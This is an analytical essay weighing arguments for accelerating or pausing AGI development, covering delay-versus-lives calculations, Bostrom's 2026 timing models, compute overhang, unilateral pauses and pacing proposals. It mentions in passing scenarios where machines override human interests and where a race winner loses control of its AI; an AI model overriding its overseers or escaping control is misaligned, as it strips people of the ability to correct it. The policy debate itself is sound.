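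Reports that many people want machines to succeed humanity usually describe a milder view. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, distinguishes true successionism, in which machines kill people or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which well-aligned machines govern for people's benefit. He considers the first very bad and the second plausible. As an example of the second, he imagines human politicians running for president against an AI that can't lie and wants only to serve the public.

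*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who casually told Teslo that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by a machine, though he didn't prefer it. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's informal estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, which she made three weeks after moving to San Francisco. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that some Anthropic employees think humanity should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Ball told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people don't always think it's good.

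Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as writing that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that this matches Amodei's earlier public statements. But he thinks most AI companies have rejected handover without a better plan for what happens once superintelligence exists. If he is right, machines could end up in charge even though few people wanted that.

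## Does each year of delay cost more lives than it saves?

The humanitarian case for speed is that if AGI would cure disease and end poverty, everyone who dies while waiting for it dies unnecessarily. About 60 million people die each year. Whether a delay causes more deaths than it prevents depends mostly on how much safer it would make AGI, and on whether we count people who don't exist yet.

Singularitarians were already making this argument around 2000. In his early essay "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky wrote that he had "had it" with a planet where 150,000 people die every day.

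### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen (2023) makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He thinks AI could deal with scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war.

He is right that delay can have victims. If a government held back a working vaccine for a year, people would die because of the delay, even if nobody could name them in advance. But murder requires an intent to kill, and people who want to slow AI down are trying to prevent deaths. A regulator who waits for the results of a drug trial also lets some patients die to protect others. Anyone who counts the deaths that slowing AI would cause also has to count those that hurrying it would cause. Fortune (2023) raised this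 objection the day after the manifesto appeared, and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

Some people now want to halt all work towards smarter-than-human AI, but such a halt need not stop work on narrower tools, such as medical AI and self-driving cars. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving cars could prevent many of those deaths without superintelligence. The case for hurrying AGI itself is strongest for ageing and for diseases that ordinary research may not cure for decades.

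Andreessen expects technology to end poverty by making things cheap. With enough intelligence and energy, he writes, physical goods would cost as little as pencils. That would help the roughly 800 million people who live on less than three dollars a day. But the world already produces enough to lift them all above that line, so extra output doesn't automatically reach the poor. Most of them live by their own labour, which would lose value if machines did the same work for less. Andreessen believes that technology raises wages, and he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". If he is wrong about wages, the poor may have no income to buy the cheap goods.

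### The break-even calculation

Suppose that AGI will either kill everyone or end death for everyone as soon as it arrives, and that only people now alive count. The United Nations puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion and deaths at roughly 60 million a year, so about 0.73% of humanity would die during a year's delay. To save as many lives on average as are lost, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

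More exactly, let d be the share of people who die during the year, p the risk of extinction if AGI arrives now, and p′ the risk if it arrives a year later. Waiting leaves more people alive if

p − p′ > d(1 − p′)

The expected number of lives lost by waiting falls as p′ grows, because people who die during the delay might not have survived AGI anyway. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

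| Assumption | Break-even fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Success ends all death, only living people count, and p′ is small | 0.73 |
| AGI would prevent only a third of deaths | 0.24 |
| AGI would give those it saves ten more years, while extinction would cost the average person 40 | 0.18 |
| AGI would still have a 50% chance of killing everyone after the delay | 0.37 |
| A year of waiting adds 0.1 points of extinction risk from other causes | 0.83 |
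| Extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, which count equally | 0.06 |

Even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, delaying AGI by a year would push the whole schedule back by a year and lead to about a year's worth of additional deaths. The number would be lower if ordinary medicine found the same cures in the meantime.

People who agree about the value of life can still disagree about delay because they differ on how risky AGI is. Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, a year's delay lowers it by two points and saves about three times as many lives as it loses. If the risk starts at 2%, the delay lowers it by only 0.2 points and loses more than three times as many lives as it saves. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work reduces the risk, and some advocates of speed think a delay would make AGI more dangerous.

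### Do people who don't exist yet count?

Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though every delay in settling space wastes potential lives. Those lives are lost because stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of happy people.

Bostrom reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. If humanity's future might last a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom put the figure at over ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.73 points when only living people count.

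Philosophers call the view that only existing people matter "person-affecting", and the view that possible people matter too "impersonal". The main argument for the person-affecting view is that someone who is never conceived misses nothing, whereas a woman who dies of cancer this year loses the rest of her life. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making existing people happy but are neutral about creating more people who would be happy.

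Derek Parfit found a problem with this view. Suppose a country uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poor. The policy also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so those descendants would never have existed without it. It has made none of them worse off, but most of us still think it was wrong. Parfit's example is good evidence that we owe something to people who will exist, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to make sure anyone will exist. "Astronomical Waste" depends on that duty.

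Compromise is hard because the number of possible future people is so large. If the Earth supported eight billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for 80 years, about 10¹⁷ people would live on it. Even if each of them counted for a millionth as much as a living person, together they would count for about 12 times as much as everyone alive today. Many people distrust any argument whose result depends on such a tiny weight, and nobody knows whether humanity would last that long even if AGI went well.

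### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones studied a different tradeoff in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), one in which the main reward for taking the risk is economic growth. In his first example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains.

Each further year adds 10% to consumption and a 1% risk of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with a ratio of six between the two. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

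| γ | Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| 2 | Half the last doubling | 4.5 | 1.57 times the start | 4.4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the last doubling | 2.4 | 1.27 times the start | 2.4% |

If γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, a planner with γ at 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make people 55 times richer. With γ at 2, even immediate, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. So for people who are already comfortable, more wealth is a weak reason to risk extinction. People in extreme poverty have much more to gain from extra income.

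Longer lives can justify more risk than higher incomes can, because extra years needn't lose value as quickly as extra money does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years without changing incomes, someone who valued every year equally would accept a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Jones's planner would tolerate much more total risk if AI could reduce mortality.

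### What does Bostrom's 2026 model recommend?

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and often favours speed. He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

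His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

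(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But if superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on AI nearly eliminating death from ageing.

Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk while people wait. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gives the best delays for different starting risks:

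| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly cuts in risk are relative, so a 10% cut takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting doesn't lower the risk and people keep dying in the meantime, so launching immediately is best even at a risk of 80%. If safety work reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough.

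Many of these delays are too short, because the model has too many people dying early on. Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years of life by setting everyone's chance of dying at one in 40 each year, so 2.5% of humanity, or about 200 million people, would die in the first year of waiting. His own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75%. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are fairly young.

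This makes a large difference. Solving the model shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the death rate before AGI, m₁ is the death rate after it, and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is 19% with Bostrom's numbers, so a planner who starts at a 20% risk waits only eight months. With the real death rate, p* drops to about 6% and the same planner waits roughly ten years, even after allowing for the rising death rate of people now alive as they age. The correction makes no difference if safety work doesn't reduce the risk.

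Under other assumptions, Bostrom gets different results. If people care 3% less about each successive year, and the risk stays at 50% however long they wait, it becomes best never to launch. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, it becomes best to launch immediately. He also allows for people caring less about extra years when they already expect many, which makes them somewhat more cautious.

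Bostrom's most elaborate models separate the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after it arrives, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for some time after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If the planner can also speed up research, it is best to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

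This is the closest Bostrom comes to the accelerationists, but he still wants a pause at the end. His advice depends on rates of safety progress that he chose for illustration. It also requires a developer to stop for months or longer while rivals catch up, and he puts the leading companies' advantage at a few months. When he adds repeated safety tests to the same scenario and assumes that nobody knows the starting risk, the best policy still leaves a high risk at launch, an average 17% chance of catastrophe.

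Bostrom also points out that people have different interests in when AGI is launched. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying this year gains from a year's delay if it cuts the risk from AGI by just over 0.07 percentage points. An 80-year-old, whose chance of dying is around 5%, would need a cut of nearly five points. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that prioritizes the worst-off has a further reason to hurry. He considers the reply that people over seventy have already had a full life, but suspects that it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

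The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different views of whose lives count morally. Bostrom told readers on LessWrong that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, and that he regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics. His paper is less guarded in places. In the version on his website, he writes that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the LessWrong version he calls this "plausible". He adds that his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

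### How have people answered the paper?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what living people want. They may want their children to be happy, the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours speed, and that AI might help them understand the world better. He agreed that people's wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write. Leaving it out is a serious gap, because the wishes of people alive today ought to count even on a person-affecting view.

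Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration and forget its qualifications. Bostrom found that plausible. Within days, Clark (2026) introduced the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark mentioned the case for slowing down at the end, but he summarised the paper as accepting a "non-zero" chance of human extinction, which doesn't convey that its limits run as high as 97%.

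Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under the simplest model, people in 1900 should have accepted a 90% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. Someone who holds the person-affecting view consistently can reply that later generations would not have missed out, because they would never have existed, though most of us are glad that people in 1900 didn't have that choice.

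Defenders of the paper doubt that people care so much about the distant future. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that people don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But far more people did regard it as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. Bostrom argued that governments spend much less on future generations than on the present one. His critic accepted this but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

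The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to deny responsibility. If the conclusions upset people, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view, but he chose to publish that analysis first. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey. His stronger objection is that Bostrom never discusses consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

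Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. He also said that the process that settles the matter will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he wanted to help people decide what to push for. These points explain why the calculation might be useful, but they don't give a company the right to act on it for everyone else.

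Some readers asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to extending life without superintelligence. In a brief discussion, he writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for AGI, during which fewer people would die than in ten years at current death rates. He tests what happens if death rates fall, but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He later told readers that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

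## Would slowing down make AGI more dangerous?

Estimates of the lives lost to delay usually assume that waiting makes AGI safer, or at worst changes nothing. Some advocates of speed argue that waiting would do harm because a slowdown would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, let careless developers take the lead, turn into a permanent ban, or give a few people control over the technology. All of these could happen, but their likelihood depends a good deal on the design of the slowdown.

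### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Goertzel and Pitt's case for an early start included the overhang argument, that unused computing power builds up while developers wait. OpenAI also made this argument in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which considers whether AGI will arrive soon or late, and whether the "takeoff" to much more powerful successors will be slow or fast. Many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and to leave less of an overhang, which would slow the takeoff and give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

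AI improves through better algorithms, better chips and more money. A ban on large training runs slows work on algorithms somewhat, but chip makers keep improving their chips. When the ban ends, companies can go straight to a model they would otherwise have reached through several smaller ones, and researchers lose the chance to find faults in the smaller ones. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the same position and adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. It also concedes that longer timelines might bring safety gains large enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

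The size of the jump would depend partly on how long the pause lasted and how fast computing grew. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Suppose that without a pause the largest training runs would use four times as much computing each year. That is close to the rate implied by the research group Epoch AI's estimate, cited in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's is feasible by 2030. Epoch has also estimated that a dollar buys roughly 30% more AI computing each year, and that the world's total stock grows about 3.3-fold a year because companies are buying more chips as well as better ones.

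| What continues for two years | Growth per year | Change in computing for the largest run | Equivalent in ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve, but spending stays flat | 1.3 times | 1.7 times, all at once | 4.5 months |
| Chips improve and spending keeps growing | 3.3 times | 11 times, all at once | 21 months |
| Everything (no pause) | 4 times | 16 times, gradually | 24 months |

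If only chips improve during a two-year pause, the overhang of unused computing power is minor. If spending keeps growing too, most of two years' growth in training runs happens at once when the pause ends. Even then, the largest run is no bigger than it would have been without a pause. The growth is just less gradual, and only if companies may use all their chips on the first day after the pause. An agreement could instead let the permitted size of training runs double every six months, which would restore the old pace without the jump.

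Governments could also limit the chips themselves. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that stopping AI requires targeting chips. Limiting them would prevent most of the overhang, but could also reduce economic growth. Semafor points out that existing AI could drive years of growth during a pause if data centres kept expanding, but that expansion would build up the overhang.

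One old argument for short timelines is that faster progress now may force slower progress later. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists it among the objections to slowing down. The argument works if developers use up a fixed supply of computing, but in practice impressive AI has attracted investors, who have paid for far more chips. OpenAI's success with ChatGPT helped create the growth in spending that makes the second row of the table so much worse than the first.

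OpenAI has since become more open to slowing down. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company calls the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and hopes that safety research can help decide whether the whole field should slow as it nears recursive self-improvement. Altman wrote in September 2026 that "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2023 OpenAI wanted AGI early so that takeoff could be slow. Anyone who thinks takeoff is now starting can use the same reasoning to argue for slowing down.

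The table leaves out ideas, which also accumulate. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI's help with research. If so, banning only large training runs would let knowledge accumulate through small experiments. The best evidence would come from measuring how much a company gains from small experiments while its large runs are on hold. Anthropic has created a modest test by delaying its next large run for six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects ongoing smaller research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

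### Would careful developers lose to careless ones?

If only careful developers slow down, the first AGI may come from somebody who cares less about safety. This worries many people who would love to see AI stop. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that a careful company should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which he calls "SURA". He prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the most careful companies to stay ahead for as long as possible and then use their lead for safety research at the last moment, when they have the most advanced systems to study. A company that stops alone today gives up the chance to do this.

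Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company can stop training on the condition that others follow, and resume if they don't. In the meantime, it would move its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them.

Some invented numbers show how much the condition matters. Suppose that the leading company's AGI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, a careless rival's 30%, and an AGI built after a joint pause 5%. If the leader stops for good and the others follow with probability s, the overall risk is

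5% × s + 30% × (1 − s)

This is below 10% only if s is more than 80%. If the leader instead resumes when nobody follows, and the lost time raises its own risk from 10% to 12%, s only has to exceed 29%. Irving admits that companies may find a conditional pause harder to agree to than a simple one, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

The size of a lead limits how long the leader can wait without being overtaken. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A reader's comment in Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, supports the six-month figure. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index of many tests, exactly six months after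 an American model first passed that score. The comparison covers only released models, so the gap between the best unreleased systems may differ.

Abu Baker concludes that American companies could slow down for a month without losing the lead to China. That seems right, but a two-year pause would need China's agreement. The figures also suggest that each American company has more to fear from the others than from China during a short delay. American law could slow all of those companies together.

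Speed also doesn't guarantee that a leader keeps its lead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns that China will steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a superintelligence if laboratories race without better security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). A thief who copies the finished model gets the results of years of work at almost no cost. Poor security also makes it dangerous to slow down late, because a very powerful system that a company holds back for safety reasons may leak. Christiano therefore wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms now, until security and alignment are ready.

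Another argument for speed is that faster AGI development could make relations between states more stable. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues this in "Racing Toward Clarity", a chapter in a 2025 RAND collection on the AI race. Wars often begin because each side misjudges the other's strength or intentions, so better information can prevent them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite her chapter in accepting that AGI might reduce such mistakes and be less prone to emotion than human leaders. They also think it might help monitor arms control agreements.

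But they expect a race to produce more confusion than clarity. AI is harder to measure than planes and missiles, which inspectors can count, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. So two countries could each believe they would win a war. A country might also fear that its rival's superintelligence will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, which could make it quicker to attack in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure, but a mistaken fear might be enough to start a war.

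Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States might lose the race it starts, and that whoever wins might lose control of the system. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so an American sprint might push it to start.

Their reply to the case for speed is persuasive about the period before AGI. A faster race shortens that period, but it also shifts the balance of power more quickly and leaves less time to correct a misunderstanding. The situation might become clearer afterwards if everyone could see who had AGI and what it could do. Kreps's case would be stronger if governments could reliably measure one another's systems, but such measurements would also make it easier to agree to slow down.

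Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, consider a treaty with China to pause AI development a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they say they expect a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese presidents into an emergency deal instead, but that nobody can confidently verify today that China has stopped. A working way to verify this would do more than anything else to settle the argument about China. Better evidence of what Chinese laboratories are trying to build would also help.

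### Would a pause ever end?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably mean never building it. In wolajacy's account, only two forces drive AI progress, steadily improving chips and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so if a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and an "AI winter" would follow, like the long funding slumps of the 1970s and late 1980s.

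When the chip maker Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, market prices fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). wolajacy treats this as a sign of how easily a pause could frighten investors. It also shows that a government may step in to rescue the industry when investors panic.

An AI winter would slow progress a great deal. If budgets stayed flat and computing power per dollar grew by 30% a year, a hundredfold increase in computing power would take about 18 years. If computing power grew fourfold a year, it would take just over three. That is still only a delay of about 15 years, and both earlier winters ended even though AI was worth far less to its customers then. Companies could also keep earning some revenue from the models they already have.

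This argument is also hard to combine with the one about overhang. A large overhang builds up only if companies keep buying chips during the pause, while a winter sets in only if they stop. The more likely one outcome is, the less likely the other, though a critic of pauses can reasonably fear both because nobody knows how investors would react.

Noahpinion reports evidence on both sides of wolajacy's claim about investment. METR's finding suggests that research progress now depends on AI's own contribution as well as on money, which would make progress easier to restart. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, so a field that lost its investors might take a long time to recover.

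Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because, if AI is as valuable as its advocates believe, people won't forget about it. She compares people who worry about one to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She says she wrote her points quickly and may be missing something.

A technology could stall for lack of political support. American utilities almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s because of opposition and rising costs. The industry has never recovered its old pace, although reactors remained useful and engineers knew how to build them. Other countries, including France and later China, kept building them, so the technology survived. If both leading AI powers agreed to a pause, fewer countries would keep building, so the pause would be more likely to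 last.

How large would the danger of a permanent stop have to be to rule out a pause? Suppose that a pause cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but has a chance r of never ending. If never building AGI were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile only if

(1 − r) × 90% > 80%

so r must be below 11%. If a world without AGI were worth half as much as one where AGI goes well, the limit would rise to 25%. Most people who don't expect AGI to make them immortal would probably put its value higher still, since such a world would resemble the present one. wolajacy's conclusion therefore needs both a high chance of permanence and a very low opinion of life without superintelligence.

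A pause would be less likely to become permanent if it had a fixed end date, after which companies could resume unless governments voted to extend it. Shorter halts could help show how such a pause would affect investors. If a company's backers stay through a delay of several months, the momentum isn't as fragile as wolajacy fears.

### Who would control the brake?

Whoever enforces a slowdown would have power over the companies that build AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's call for a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks strict rules would suit large companies, which would help write them.

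Critics who don't favor acceleration share some of these suspicions. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere, but notes that the extra time would also give leading laboratories a strategic advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei had compared the independent evaluators he invites into Anthropic to bank regulators, and Karpf answers that bank regulators matter because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf shares Le Pogam's distrust of rules that the companies write, but wants a stronger state, which Le Pogam fears.

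The United States government has already used such power on a small scale. In June 2026 it used export controls to halt Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who wants AI paused, welcomed the precedent in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, though he thought officials had acted "like a clown show" and for bad motives. The host Prakash Narayanan called the move a small tyranny and said that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. That is a good argument against improvised orders, but a law that applied to everyone above the same computing threshold, with a right of appeal, would leave officials much less room to punish companies they dislike.

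In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz replies to the worry that steering AI at all means giving some group of people a way to steer it. He accepts that this is dangerous and concludes that people should work out the best way to do it.

Speeding up also concentrates power. Few companies can pay for the largest training runs, and some scholars think the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest of the world. OpenAI hoped in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that wide access to its models would lead to "decentralized power". But customers who rent a model have little control over it, since the company can change the terms or end the service. A slowdown might spread power more widely by giving smaller developers and other countries time to catch up, unless the rules keep them out.

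The number of independent developers within, say, six months of the leader would be a useful measure. If it shrinks while companies race, speed isn't protecting anyone from concentrated power. Le Pogam was right about who would benefit from a licensing law if the number shrinks after one passes, but this can't be tested until a country tries it.

### Positions between speed and a pause

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to choose which technologies to accelerate, an approach he called d/acc in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He would put money and talent first into technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people check facts. Well-protected people have less need of a powerful authority to keep them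 safe, so d/acc responds to the worry about control as well as to the dangers of AI.

But many tools help attackers as well as defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them, and the criminal needs only one flaw that the company has missed. Defences also take time to reach everyone. A patch doesn't protect a hospital with old computers until the hospital installs it. Buterin's approach will work where an advance helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers can study this by comparing how soon people patch new flaws with how soon attackers use them. It is less clear what would count as a defence against a superintelligence.

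In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin proposed going beyond defence with stricter legal liability and, if that wasn't enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, which is an ingenious way to stop anyone using it to favour their friends. But the cut would leave an enormous overhang, because the idle chips could all start again at once, so the plan would also need a gradual restart.

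Others want AI development to continue at a controlled speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers pacing, which would let developers go faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up. He also warns that nobody has defined pacing well enough to enforce it, and that politicians may rush to adopt a poor version if nobody prepares a better one. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* distinguishes slowing down from building the option to do so. Someone who doubts that AI is close to automating its own research could still support building the option.

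OpenAI has suggested one measure, called perplexity, according to Mowshowitz. It published how its models' perplexity has changed over time and invited other companies to do the same. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Regulators could in principle limit how fast it falls. But it measures only the early stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still make large gains by training the model further on difficult tasks.

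In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology and management, argues for pacing in terms meant to appeal to accelerationists. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular with soldiers and racing drivers, which means that people who hurry lose more time correcting their mistakes than they saved. By this reasoning, accelerationists should worry about accidents, because if the Harris brothers are right that a disaster would force an emergency halt, a few months of careful testing could prevent years of lost progress.

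That reasoning would persuade even someone who cared only about reaching AGI soon. But it depends on slower development causing fewer serious accidents, which companies could help establish by publishing their incidents and how much testing came before each one. It also depends on governments reacting strongly to accidents. If they don't, a developer in a hurry has less to lose by risking one.

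## Which companies say they want AGI sooner, and have they held to it?

The start-up Mechanize openly wants AGI sooner. Most larger companies say they want to build AGI or superintelligence and lead the field, which makes them hurry but isn't quite the same as wanting AGI sooner. In September 2026, the heads of several of these larger companies called for a slower pace. By early December, Anthropic had kept the most specific promise it made that month, and OpenAI had kept only part of a similar promise.

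### What the companies say they want

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in 2025 to bring about "the full automation of the economy". It builds simulated workplaces where AI developers can train their systems to do office jobs. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the founders promise material abundance, cures that could lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and they conclude that people should speed up automation. Profit is another reason. When Besiroglu launched the company, he described its potential market as the wages of everyone in the world, about $60 trillion a year. An AI that could do every job would be an AGI on almost any definition, so Mechanize is clearly a group that openly aims to speed up AGI.

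Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to realise artificial superintelligence. He meant an AI 10,000 times as intelligent as a person, though there is no unit for measuring this, and he expected it within about ten years. He says he wants it for the progress of humanity. SoftBank has since invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, which is consistent with that aim. Its stake in OpenAI also becomes more valuable when other investors share Son's excitement.

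OpenAI argued in 2023 that an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff would be safest. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He admitted that OpenAI might completely fail at this goal, but thought the public should know about it. The main reason he offers is faster scientific discovery. Companies automate AI research to make AI improve faster, so speed is also an explicit aim for OpenAI.

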